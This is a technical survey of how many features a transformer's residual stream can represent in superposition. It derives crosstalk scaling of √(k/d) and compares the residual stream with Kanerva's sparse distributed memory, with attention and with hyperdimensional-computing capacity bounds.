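# Interference limits on how many features a residual stream can hold cleanly

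## Features, directions and crosstalk in the residual stream

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token position. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the token's embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Its width, d, ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and many models with seven or eight billion parameters have d = 4,096.

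Layers communicate only through the residual stream, which has few dimensions for the amount of information it carries. A single MLP layer, the block of neurons that follows the attention step, typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the layers above contain about as many again. The stream's individual coordinates have no particular meaning, because rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so researchers look for meaning in directions.

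A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the model to represent, such as whether the text is in French or whether a sentence is a question. Each feature has a value and, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), its own direction. When the feature is active, the model adds that direction to the stream, scaled by the feature's value. The idea goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

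Nobody knows how many features a large model has. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggests that Claude may have at least a hundred times more than the 13 million in one learned dictionary. The dictionary included features for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections, and Olah supposes there are at least a hundred of these per neighbourhood. His estimate is a guess based on what the model knows, and the model might instead represent a coffee shop as a combination of more common features. But even 13 million is more than 3,000 times the number of dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream.

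A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions. If the number of features, m, is larger than d, some of their directions must overlap, where the overlap of two unit directions is their dot product. Representing more features than dimensions is called superposition. Sparsity keeps the resulting interference tolerable, because only a small number of features, k, are active on any one token, and inactive features don't interfere with the others.

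### Splitting a reading into signal, crosstalk and noise

Written out, the picture is a sum:

x = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + zₘuₘ + e

The vector x is the residual stream at one token position. Each uᵢ is a feature direction of length one, zᵢ is the value of that feature on this token, and e is the part of x that the listed features leave out. All but k of the zᵢ are zero. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bases its theory on the same sum without e.

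To estimate the value of feature i, one takes the dot product of x with a readout direction rᵢ. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split the result into three terms:

rᵢ·x = (rᵢ·uᵢ)zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (rᵢ·uⱼ)zⱼ + rᵢ·e

The first term is the signal, the feature's true value multiplied by how well the readout direction lines up with the feature direction. The second is the crosstalk, or interference, summed over every other feature j. Each active feature in the sum contributes its value times the dot product of its direction with rᵢ. These contributions can be positive or negative, so crosstalk can raise or lower the reading. The third term is residual noise. In a trained model, the division between crosstalk and noise depends on which features have been identified, because any unidentified feature is included in e.

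A feature's readout direction can differ from the feature's own direction. Take two features in a plane, with directions u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), whose overlap is 0.6. The matched readout r₁ = u₁ returns 0.6 for the first feature when only the second is active, with value one. The fitted readout r₁ = (1, −0.75) removes this crosstalk because its dot product is 1 with u₁ and 0 with u₂. However, its length is 1.25, so its response to random noise is a quarter larger than the matched readout's. The feature directions themselves may overlap a good deal, but, as Garg and colleagues stress, each feature's readout direction has to be nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' directions.

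Once m exceeds d, though, no set of readouts removes all the crosstalk. To remove it all, the m-by-m table of dot products rᵢ·uⱼ would need ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That table would have rank m, but dot products of d-dimensional vectors form a table of rank at most d.

### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

The common tools for studying the stream all work with such directions. A linear probe uses a readout direction and a threshold, usually fitted to labelled examples, to decide whether a feature is present. Its accuracy can depend a good deal on which feature it is meant to detect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer trained on move records of the board game Othello. Probes for "black stone" against "white stone" reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone"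 reached 99%.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the stream to see how the model's behaviour changes. In the best-known example, researchers amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model started writing about the bridge. A successful probe shows only that one can decode a property from the stream. Lee and colleagues point out that one has to intervene to learn whether the model uses that property.

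When researchers have no labels, they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds the stream's vectors from a few learned directions at a time. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) write its training loss as the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active units, called latents. Each latent has an encoder direction for reading from the stream (its readout direction) and a decoder direction that goes into the reconstruction (a candidate feature direction), and these can differ.

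### How large the crosstalk should be

Random directions give a baseline for overlap. If u is a fixed unit vector and v is a second unit vector drawn with every direction equally likely, we can rotate the axes so that u lies along the first one without changing the overlap u·v. The overlap is then v's first coordinate. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to one and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The typical (root-mean-square) overlap is therefore 1/√d. For d = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives the same derivation but warns that it sets a scale and guarantees nothing about learned vectors.

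When k features are active, each with value one, the crosstalk in a matched readout of some other feature is the sum of k overlaps. Each overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the crosstalk averages zero. Squaring the sum gives the squares of the k overlaps, which average 1/d each, plus products of different overlaps, which average zero because the directions are independent. The mean square is therefore k/d, and the typical crosstalk is √(k/d). For d = 4,096 and k = 64, this is 0.125, an eighth of the reading from an active feature of value one.

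Typical crosstalk does not depend on the total number of features, m. With 64 active features, it is 0.125 whether the model has ten thousand features or ten billion. However, m does affect the worst overlap between pairs. Among a million random directions, the one closest to a given feature direction overlaps it by nearly 0.08, about five times the typical overlap between two directions. Crosstalk also depends on the values of the active features. When they are unequal, the sum of their squares replaces k, so a single feature with value 10 disturbs the other readings as much as a hundred features with value 1.

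The square root comes from positive and negative overlaps cancelling, but they don't always cancel. If all 64 overlaps had the typical size and the same sign, they would add up to 64 × 1/64 = 1, as large as the signal. This is extremely unlikely for any given set of 64 random directions, but about half of all features overlap a given one positively, so a large pool always contains some sets of 64 that do this. The √(k/d) rule is therefore a per-input guarantee, meaning that it holds with high probability for a given set of active features. With a linear readout, a uniform guarantee, which covers every possible set, needs a width that grows nearly with the square of k.

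Training can hardly find directions that overlap less, on average, than random ones. Shi and colleagues give a classical bound under which the squared overlaps of m unit directions, summed over all ordered pairs, come to at least m(m − d)/d. When m is many times d, this is an average of about 1/d per pair, the same as for random directions. Training can still choose which pairs overlap. If it puts the overlap between features that seldom occur together, √(k/d) overestimates the interference in a matched readout. The estimate is too low if features that often occur together overlap with the same sign.

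*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) provides some evidence from trained models. It examines four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with sizes from around 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the language model head, the final matrix that turns the stream into a score for each possible next token, the mean squared overlap between rows roughly follows 1/d. These rows are token directions, which can be read directly from the model's weights. The measurement does not cover features in the middle layers, whose directions have to be estimated first.

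Near-orthogonality is also weak evidence of meaningful structure, because even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. Lee and colleagues report that this observation, made by others, weakened some researchers' earlier claim that nearly right angles between the directions of unrelated concepts were a sign of such structure.

### Three questions behind "capacity"

Shi and colleagues count seven quantities that the literature calls capacity. For crosstalk, we only need to distinguish three questions: how many directions fit, how many features can be active at once, and how accurately one can read each feature.

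The number of directions that fit depends on how much overlap is tolerated. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions overlap by more than ε, in either direction, with probability at most 2·exp(−dε²/2), and m directions form about m²/2 pairs. If m is below exp(dε²/4), the expected number of pairs that exceed this limit is less than one, so at least one set of m directions has no such pair. For d = 4,096, this allows about 28,000 directions at ε = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ at ε = 0.2. The constant in the exponent varies with the construction, as *Representational Capacity* (2026) notes, but the count grows exponentially with width.

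A space with room for many feature directions may still not allow many features to be active at once. Shi and colleagues give the example of three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. These are as well separated as three directions in a plane can be, but they sum to zero, so having all three features equally active produces the same point as having none active, and no decoder can tell the two cases apart. For random directions and matched readouts, typical crosstalk is roughly √(k/d), where k is the number of active features, each with value one, and d is the dimension of the residual stream. At d = 4,096, keeping typical crosstalk to 0.25 allows 256 active features, and at k = 4,096 the crosstalk is as large as the signal.

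The accuracy a reading needs depends on its use. With a typical crosstalk of 0.125, a value of one is easy to distinguish from zero, but 0.5 and 0.6 are indistinguishable. A yes-or-no decision can therefore tolerate many more active features than a computation that needs the value itself. The claim that a stream "can hold" a billion features may be true as a count of directions, but it doesn't establish whether a later layer could read any of them to within ten per cent.

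### The linear representation hypothesis and its exceptions

All of this assumes that each feature is a single direction and that the contributions of different features add up. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. In the same Anthropic notes, Olah distinguishes its claim that features are one-dimensional from its claim that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah considers the second claim much deeper, because most interpretability work could accommodate multi-dimensional features with little change, whereas a failure of addition would send it "back to the drawing board". The crosstalk equation can also accommodate multi-dimensional features, since the sum still holds when zᵢuᵢ is replaced with a vector from a small subspace.

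The first claim has good counterexamples. Engels and colleagues define a feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would fail this test because they are roughly independent, but days of the week come much closer to passing. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the seven days lie in calendar order around a circle, and interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use such circles for problems like adding days to a weekday.

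Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, cast doubt on whether the circle is continuous. They moved Llama-3.1-8B's early-layer representation of a weekday around the ring in equal steps, and the model's behaviour barely changed near each day but changed quickly in between. Mentioning a clock time shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, against 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and pushing it along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. They conclude that the days behave like seven discrete states. Even so, the seven share a plane, and those angles between neighbours imply overlaps of 0.5 to 0.7 within that plane, at least thirty times the random figure. Crosstalk between Monday and Tuesday therefore does not follow the 1/√d rule, though it probably does little harm in ordinary text, where a token seldom names two days at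 once.

A model can represent a quantity along a curve that spans several dimensions even when a linear probe reads that quantity accurately. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line to decide when to break it. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation takes six dimensions. Removing those dimensions seriously harmed performance only where the next token was a line break, which suggests that the model uses the curve. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) uses a similar helix as the target shape for training Llama-3.1-8B to break lines better.

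Failures of addition are rarer. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to repeat a sequence. The smallest networks marked each position by the magnitude of the vector. The positions form layers like those of an onion, so any single direction passes through the layers for several positions. Larger networks trained on the same task stored the tokens in separate linear subspaces.

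## Kanerva's sparse distributed memory

Researchers worked out how crosstalk builds up in a shared memory decades before transformers. In the 1988 book *Sparse distributed memory*, Pentti Kanerva of NASA's Ames Research Center proposed a model of human long-term memory that adds thousands of binary words into the same counters and can still recover each one. The model is simple enough that one can calculate how much noise the other words add when one word is recalled, and how many words the memory can store before recall fails.

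### Writing and reading

Kanerva (1993), in *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models*, extends ordinary computer memory, which stores each word at an address, to very long addresses, typically 1,000 bits. Nobody could build a storage location for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible addresses, so the designer builds locations only at a random sample of them, for example a million.

An arbitrary address almost never matches one of these locations exactly, so each write or read activates every location whose address differs from the given one in at most a fixed number of bits, called the activation radius. Two random 1,000-bit addresses differ in about 500 bits, with a standard deviation of about 16. A radius of 451 is about three standard deviations below that, so it includes only 1,072 of the million locations on average.

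Every location has a row of counters, one for each bit of the word, all starting at zero. Writing a word changes the counters in every activated location, adding 1 where the word has a 1 and subtracting 1 where it has a 0. Nothing gets erased, so each location ends up with the sum of all the words written at addresses within 451 bits of it. Reading adds up the counters of the activated locations, bit by bit, and returns a 1 wherever the total is positive and a 0 elsewhere.

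A word can also serve as its own address, so that a damaged copy can retrieve the original. In one of Kanerva's demonstrations, the memory stores nine versions of a 256-bit picture of a circle, each with 20% noise. Reading with a tenth noisy version returns a cleaner circle than any of the nine, because the parts they share add up while their separate errors tend to cancel. Crosstalk between similar patterns can therefore be helpful, but the calculations below are for unrelated patterns, with random addresses and words.

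### The signal-to-noise ratio

Suppose the memory holds T patterns and we read at the exact address of one of them. The read activates the same S locations that the write did, so the total for each bit includes S copies of the correct value, which form the signal.

Every other pattern contributes one copy of its own bit for each location it shares with the read. Let I be the number of shared locations and λ its average. With bits written as +1 and −1, the pattern adds either I or −I to the total, which averages zero and has a variance equal to the average of I². The shared locations are few and scattered at random, so I roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the average of I² is about λ + λ². The λ² term is there because copies of the same pattern all carry the same bit and can't cancel one another.

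Variances of independent contributions add. Including the variation in the number of target copies, which is about S, the ratio of signal to noise is

SNR = S / √(S + (T − 1)(λ + λ²))

Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, calculate the overlaps exactly for 1,000-bit addresses, a million locations and a radius of 451. An exact query shares 1,072 locations with its target and about 1.1 with a pattern 500 bits away. With 10,000 stored patterns, the total for each bit then contains 1,072 copies of the right answer and about 11,000 copies of other patterns' bits. The copies from other patterns mostly cancel, leaving noise with a standard deviation of about 156. The signal-to-noise ratio is 6.9, and the chance of getting a given bit wrong is a few in a trillion.

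With 100,000 patterns, the signal is still 1,072, but the noise grows to about 482 and the signal-to-noise ratio falls to 2.2. About 1.3% of bits are now wrong, or about 13 in a 1,000-bit word. Storing ten times as many patterns only about triples the noise, but that is enough to take recall from nearly perfect to almost always containing errors.

The formula slightly overstates the ratio because some random patterns lie closer than 500 bits and the target's overlap varies more than a Poisson count would. Bricken and Pehlevan tested the formula in 200 simulations of a smaller memory, with 100-bit addresses and 10,000 locations, and found it close.

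### Capacity

A radius of 451 is larger than it should be for exact queries. If p is the fraction of locations that an address activates and L is the number of locations, then S = pL and λ = p²L, and the formula becomes

SNR² = pL / (1 + pT(1 + p²L))

If p is small, each word has few copies, so chance variation matters more, but if p is large, the read picks up the same unrelated pattern several times. Kanerva finds that the best value is p = (2LT)^(−1/3). For a million locations and 10,000 patterns, this means activating about 368 locations, which raises the ratio from 6.9 to 8.4. For 100,000 patterns, the best number is about 171, and the ratio rises from 2.2 to 3.0.

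As the memory grows with the number of patterns per location held fixed, the number of locations activated at the best p grows without limit and the overlap with an unrelated pattern shrinks towards zero. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore approaches √(L/T), so the number of patterns the memory can hold at a given error rate is proportional to the number of locations. If one wrong bit in a thousand is acceptable, the ratio must be about 3.1, which allows T to be 10.5% of L in the limit. A memory with a million locations can hold 96,000 patterns, or 9.6% of L. Kanerva recommends storing only 1–5% of L in practice, because real queries are seldom exact.

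The length of the address does not appear in √(L/T). This distinguishes Kanerva's design from the Hopfield network, another classic associative memory, which has one unit per bit and a connection between every two units. The number of words a Hopfield network can store is limited to a fixed fraction of the word length, about 15% if one bit in 200 may be wrong. *Comparison Between Kanerva's SDM and Hopfield‐type Neural Networks* (Keeler, 1988) shows that Kanerva's memory can exceed this limit by using more counters, but that both designs store the same amount of information per connection.

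The figure of roughly 10% also depends on the rule for writing patterns to the memory. *Kernel Memory Networks* (Iatropoulos, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) shows that Kanerva's memory is a special case of a larger family, in which each stored pattern has its own weight and training finds the weights that best separate right answers from wrong ones. Kanerva's rule gives all patterns the same weight. A linear classifier with freely chosen weights can learn up to about two random patterns per input, which here would mean two per location, or about twenty times what Kanerva's rule allows. This comparison favors the fitted weights, because at that limit they leave no margin for noise. Even so, a simple sum followed by a simple readout leaves a lot of room for improvement, much as a fitted readout of the residual stream can remove crosstalk that a matched readout picks up.

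### Critical distance

An inexact query shares fewer locations with its target, so the signal is weaker while the noise stays about the same. If the retrieved word is closer to the target than the query was, using it as the next query and repeating this a few times usually recovers the target exactly. If it is further away, repeating the process moves the result even further from the target. Kanerva's critical distance is the distance between query and target that separates these two cases.

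The table shows one round of reading at radius 451. The values for shared locations come from Bricken and Pehlevan, and the other columns are calculated with the formula above, using the smaller overlap as the signal.

| Query's distance from target (bits) | Locations shared with target | Wrong bits after one read, 10,000 patterns | Wrong bits after one read, 100,000 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,072 | 0 | 13 |
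| 10 | 796 | 0 | 49 |
| 50 | 477 | 1 | 161 |
| 100 | 286 | 31 | 276 |
| 150 | 174 | 128 | 359 |
| 200 | 103 | 249 | 415 |
| 300 | 32 | 416 | 473 |

With 10,000 patterns, a query 100 bits away from its target returns a word with about 31 errors, and the next read removes nearly all of them. A query 200 bits away returns a word with about 249 errors, and further reads move it towards 500, which is chance level. With 100,000 patterns, every query moves away from its target. Even an exact query returns a word with 13 errors on the first read, more than 50 on the second and more than 150 on the third. At this radius, 100,000 patterns therefore exceed the memory's capacity, if capacity means the number of patterns at which the critical distance reaches zero.

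Published values for the critical distance with 10,000 patterns differ. Kanerva's book gives 209 bits. Brogliato, Chada and Linhares (2014) reproduce this figure with a simplified calculation that omits the λ² term. It treats all 10,000 or so unrelated copies as independent, which gives a noise of about 100 instead of about 152. Bricken and Pehlevan include the term and report 188 bits. Interpolating between the rows of the table gives a lower figure, about 165. This memory can therefore recover from queries with up to about 16–20% of their bits wrong, and the exact limit depends on how one estimates the noise.

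The same issue may explain a discrepancy in Brogliato and colleagues' simulations. They expected the critical distance to reach zero at slightly under 100,000 patterns, as in Kanerva's book, but it was already very small at 40,000. They suggest that the memory fills unevenly, because one address may activate 900 locations and another 1,100. That could well contribute, but most of the gap may come from the older noise estimate. The formula with the λ² term already gives a critical distance of only about 40 bits at 40,000 patterns, and zero near 50,000.

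They also tried writing the target more than once. Writing it twice made the critical distance much larger than writing it once, and the gains slowed at around six writes. Repeated writes make the other patterns harder to read, because a pattern written w times adds w² times as much variance to their readings as a pattern written once. A strongly active feature in the residual stream similarly adds more variance to the readings of other features.

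### From stored patterns to active features

The noise calculation carries over to the residual stream almost unchanged. In a large, well-tuned sparse distributed memory, noise is √(T/L) of the signal. In the residual stream, typical crosstalk is √(k/d) of the signal for equally active features and a matched readout. Both results hold because the variances of independent contributions add. The number of stored patterns, T, corresponds to the number of active features, k, and the number of locations, L, corresponds to the width, d. The total number of features, m, corresponds to the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible words, most of which are never stored, and has no effect on typical noise in either system.

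But a limit on T would restrict how much a model can store in its weights, while a limit on k restricts how much it can represent at once. Kanerva's counters accumulate every pattern written over the memory's lifetime. Their closest counterpart in a language model is the weights, which training adjusts repeatedly and which then stay fixed. Bricken and Pehlevan draw this comparison for the MLP layers, citing work in which a model performed as well when learned, permanent key and value vectors replaced those layers. A residual-stream vector holds only the features active on one token, and the model builds a new vector for the next token.

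Teeters, Kleyko and colleagues (2023) compare the two kinds of storage in *On separating long- and short-term memories in hyperdimensional computing*. They store the 1,000 transitions of a randomly generated machine with 100 states, once in Kanerva's memory and once as a single sum of random vectors, which they regard as suited to short-term memory. To keep errors to one in a million recalls, they estimate that a binary sum vector needs about 99,000 components. Kanerva's memory needs only 512-bit words and 238 locations. It has no fewer counters in total (238 × 512 is about 122,000), but one can add locations without lengthening the words. A residual stream can't be expanded this way, because its width is fixed when the model is designed.

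Their result also shows how much capacity depends on what counts as success. They fit 1,000 items into 238 locations, more than forty times what Kanerva's 10% would allow, because a noisy word only has to be closer to the right state than to the 99 others. For the same reason, the 10% doesn't mean that a stream can hold d/10 active features. In Kanerva's memory a bit is +1 or −1, and noise has to exceed the full signal to flip it. A feature is usually zero when absent and one when present, so noise of half the signal is enough to cause a mistake. At k = d/10, a matched readout with its threshold halfway between the two values would be wrong about 6% of the time, rather than once in a thousand.

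Kanerva's memory also differs from the residual stream in applying a threshold before it sums. The threshold turns a 1,000-bit address into a list of a million locations, about a thousand of them active, and two unrelated addresses share few active locations. Kanerva describes this as blowing up the input dimension from a thousand to a million. In the worked example, an unrelated pattern typically contributes 0.14% as much as the target, about the same as for random directions in 500,000 dimensions. A linear readout of the residual stream has no comparable step before the sum. The features have already been added together in d dimensions by the time a later layer reads them.

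### Attention as an approximate version

A transformer's attention layers weight stored items nonlinearly before adding them. For each token position, a layer computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vector of every position that position can attend to. The layer multiplies each dot product by a constant β, then applies softmax, which takes the exponentials and scales them to add up to one. It uses the results as weights to average the positions' value vectors.

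Bricken and Pehlevan match this with reading from Kanerva's memory. The keys correspond to the addresses of stored patterns, the values to the stored words and the query to the address of the read. In Kanerva's memory, a pattern's weight is the number of locations it shares with the query, and for nearby patterns this number falls almost exponentially with distance. In the table, each 50-bit step from 50 to 200 bits multiplies it by about 0.6. When the address vectors are scaled to length one, the Hamming distance between them is n/2 times one minus their dot product, where n is the number of bits. A weight that falls exponentially with distance therefore rises exponentially with the dot product, as softmax weights do.

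The approximation requires vectors of length one, which standard transformers enforce only loosely through a normalisation step, and a β chosen to fit a particular activation radius. It holds for patterns near the query but fails further away, where the number of shared locations falls faster than exponentially, though the weights there are close to zero. For attention with 64-dimensional keys, Bricken and Pehlevan assume a location at each of the 2⁶⁴ possible addresses, so the memory is no longer sparse in Kanerva's sense.

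The evidence from trained models comes partly from a transformer variant that scales queries and keys to length one and learns β. Across five translation tasks, its attention heads learned values between 10 and 25, which lie among the values that correspond to the best radii for different purposes, such as tolerating noisy queries or storing as many patterns as possible. GPT-2 models do not learn β separately, so for two of them it was inferred from the largest inputs to the softmax over eight texts. Nearly all of those values were between 3 and 12. The results show that trained attention is compatible with Kanerva's memory, but they are fairly weak evidence that it works that way, because a wide range of β corresponds to some radius, the "best" radii assume random patterns, and the GPT-2 figures are only lower bounds.

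GPT-2 also departs from Kanerva's model in that some value vectors that receive little attention are very long. This matters for crosstalk because a small attention weight doesn't guarantee a small contribution. For example, a value vector of length 20 with a weight of 0.1 contributes twice as much as one of length 1 with all the weight.

Later work quantifies the effect of the exponential. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) splits the output of an attention-like memory into the wanted value and noise, which is the sum of all the other stored values, each weighted by how much its key resembles the query. If the weights are plain dot products, this noise limits how many items the memory can hold. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) calculates that, with random values, this limit is proportional to the dimension of the keys. With softmax, the limit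 can grow exponentially with the sharpness of the weighting, provided the right key matches the query better than the others do by a fixed margin.

These limits concern how many earlier tokens an attention head can tell apart, not how many features a residual stream can hold. The items in an attention layer's memory are token positions, each with its own key and value, and the softmax can suppress the wrong positions before the head sums the values. The head's output is then added to the residual stream, where typical crosstalk is again √(k/d).

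## Sums of random vectors in hyperdimensional computing

In 2009, Kanerva named a family of methods hyperdimensional computing. These methods, also known as vector symbolic architectures, are simpler than sparse distributed memory and store a collection of items in one vector. For example, Teeters and colleagues used a single sum for short-term memory.

*A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that assigns each symbol a random vector and represents a set of symbols as the sum of their vectors. A large dot product between the sum and a symbol's vector indicates that the symbol belongs to the set. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) gives the example of representing the United States as the sum of the vectors for "dollar" and "Washington,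 DC". This sum is similar to both vectors and nearly orthogonal to an unrelated one, such as the vector for "peso".

A plain sum doesn't record which items belong together. If it contains "dollar", "peso", "United States" and "Mexico", nothing in it shows which country uses which currency. The usual remedy is binding, which combines two vectors into a third that resembles neither, for instance by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate. The bound pairs are then summed, and each adds about as much crosstalk as any other random vector. In simulations by Schlegel and colleagues with vectors of +1s and −1s, storing 15 pairs took 490 dimensions, compared with 470 for 15 single vectors.

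A sum of random vectors is the closest of the older memory models to a single residual-stream vector. In *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023) write a set as a list of m zeros and ones, one for each possible item, and multiply it by a matrix whose columns are the items' random vectors. The result is the same sum as in the residual stream, with k of the values equal to one, the rest zero, and no residual noise. The sum holds only one set at a time, unlike Kanerva's counters.

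### Sensitivity and retrieval accuracy

The accuracy of reading items from such a sum depends mainly on the number of dimensions per item. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018) work this out in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* for a network that stores a sequence of k symbols, each from an alphabet of q. Before adding a new symbol's vector, the network shuffles the coordinates of the sum so far, so the same symbol has a different vector at each position. This gives m = kq directions, of which k are active, one for each position.

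To find the symbol at a given position, one takes the dot product of the sum with each of that position's q vectors and picks the largest. If the vectors have length one, the right symbol's reading averages 1 and the others average 0. Every reading also has noise of about √(k/d), the typical crosstalk. The sensitivity, s, is the gap between the two averages divided by the noise:

s = √(d/k)

The answer is correct if the right symbol's reading exceeds those of all q − 1 rivals. With a matched readout and normally distributed noise, the probability of this is

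p = ∫ φ(h) Φ(h + s)^(q−1) dh

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The variable h is the noise in the right symbol's reading, measured in standard deviations. Φ(h + s) is the chance that one rival falls below that reading, and the exponent requires all of them to do so. When s is zero, the integral equals 1/q, which is the accuracy of a random guess.

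The formula matched simulations with several kinds of random vector, including vectors of ±1s, normally distributed numbers and complex numbers. Because signal and noise shrink together, setting most of each vector's coordinates to zero made no difference until some vectors had no nonzero coordinates left.

For example, if d = 4,096 and k = 256, then s = 4. With an alphabet of 27 symbols (26 letters and a space), the formula predicts an accuracy of about 96%.

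When errors are rare, a simpler formula relates the sensitivity to the error rate ε:

s² ≈ 4[ln(q − 1) − ln(2ε)]

Each approximation behind this estimate slightly overstates the width needed. For a 1% error rate and 27 possible symbols, s² must be about 29, so a 4,096-dimensional vector can hold about 143 items. With a million possible symbols, s² must be about 71, so the vector can hold about 58. The number of possible symbols matters much less than the number of items because the required width depends only on the logarithm of the number of symbols.

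### Misses and false alarms

Reading a residual stream is usually harder than this. Each position in the sequence has exactly one symbol, so one only has to find the best candidate. Nothing fixes how many features are active on a token, so one has to compare each reading with a threshold, θ. Frady and colleagues call this task detection. For a single feature whose value is one when present and zero when absent, the error rates are:

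- Φ((θ − 1)s) for a miss, where the feature is present but its reading is below θ
- 1 − Φ(θs) for a false alarm, where the feature is absent but its reading is above θ

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses. Overall accuracy weights the two error rates by how often the feature is present, so it is a poor guide when features are sparse. If 64 of a million features are active, always answering "absent" is right more than 99.99% of the time. The table therefore gives the expected number of errors of each kind, calculated from these formulas for d = 4,096 and a million features.

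| Threshold | False alarms, 64 active | Misses, 64 active | False alarms, 256 active | Misses, 256 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.002 | 22,750 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 8,200 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2,600 | 29 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 128 |

When 64 of a million features are active, a threshold midway between zero and one produces 32 false alarms, so a third of the features that pass are inactive. A threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 nearly eliminates the false alarms. When 256 features are active, no threshold works well. Typical crosstalk is then 0.25, which is low enough to check one chosen feature with a 2.3% error rate, but far too high to find out which features are active.

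### Pairwise and subset incoherence

These are average error rates. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) instead ask how wide the vectors must be to avoid all errors when the threshold is one half. They prove a uniform guarantee and a weaker per-input one.

The uniform guarantee limits the overlap between every pair of directions to at most μ, a condition known as incoherence. The crosstalk from k active features is then at most kμ, even if all their overlaps have the maximum size and the same sign. An active feature's reading is at least 1 − kμ and an inactive feature's is at most kμ, so the threshold separates them if

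kμ < 1/2

For random directions, the largest overlap among m of them is at most about 2√(ln m/d). Substituting this for μ gives

d > 16k² ln m

The required width d grows with the square of k when we allow for the worst case, in which crosstalk grows in proportion to k. Overlaps shrink only with the square root of d, so doubling k requires quadrupling d.

The per-input guarantee requires only that the sum of the overlaps stays small for a set chosen in advance, which Thomas and colleagues call subset incoherence. In a random sum, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, and the largest crosstalk among m features is about √(2k ln(2m)/d). Keeping this below one half gives

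d > 8k ln(2m)

so the width grows only linearly with k.

For 64 active features out of a million and a 1% chance of failure, their bounds give a width of about 1.06 million for the uniform guarantee and about 9,800 for the per-input one. At d = 4,096, the same bounds allow 3 active features under the uniform guarantee and 26 under the per-input one. These widths are sufficient but not always necessary, although a linear readout that has to work for every set needs a width that grows nearly quadratically with the number of active features.

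The per-input guarantee limits the probability of failure to 1% over random choices of directions, for a fixed set of active features. In a trained model, the directions are fixed and the set changes from token to token. The guarantee still implies that at most 1% of sets fail on average over random choices of directions, provided the sets don't depend on the directions. It doesn't protect against someone who knows the directions and picks an input whose active features all interfere with the same reading.

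Comparing two sums is harder than looking up one item. Clarkson and colleagues show that a width proportional to the product of two sets' sizes is enough to count the items they share without error. For two sets of k items, this width again scales as k², even with a per-input guarantee. At d = 4,096, the dot product of two unrelated sums of 64 vectors has a standard deviation of 1, so it can't reliably distinguish sets that share one item from sets that share none.

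### Capacities in simulations

Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020), in *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, measured capacity by generating 2k random vectors, adding the first k, and comparing the sum with all 2k vectors by cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one). They used three random vocabularies for each set size and defined the limit as the size beyond which most members' similarity to the sum fell below a threshold.

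The stricter threshold was 3/√d, or three standard deviations above the average similarity between unrelated vectors of width d. At that threshold, the limits were 25, 50 and 100 items for widths of 256, 512 and 1,024. Lowering the threshold to 2/√d roughly doubled the limits, to 50, 100 and 200.

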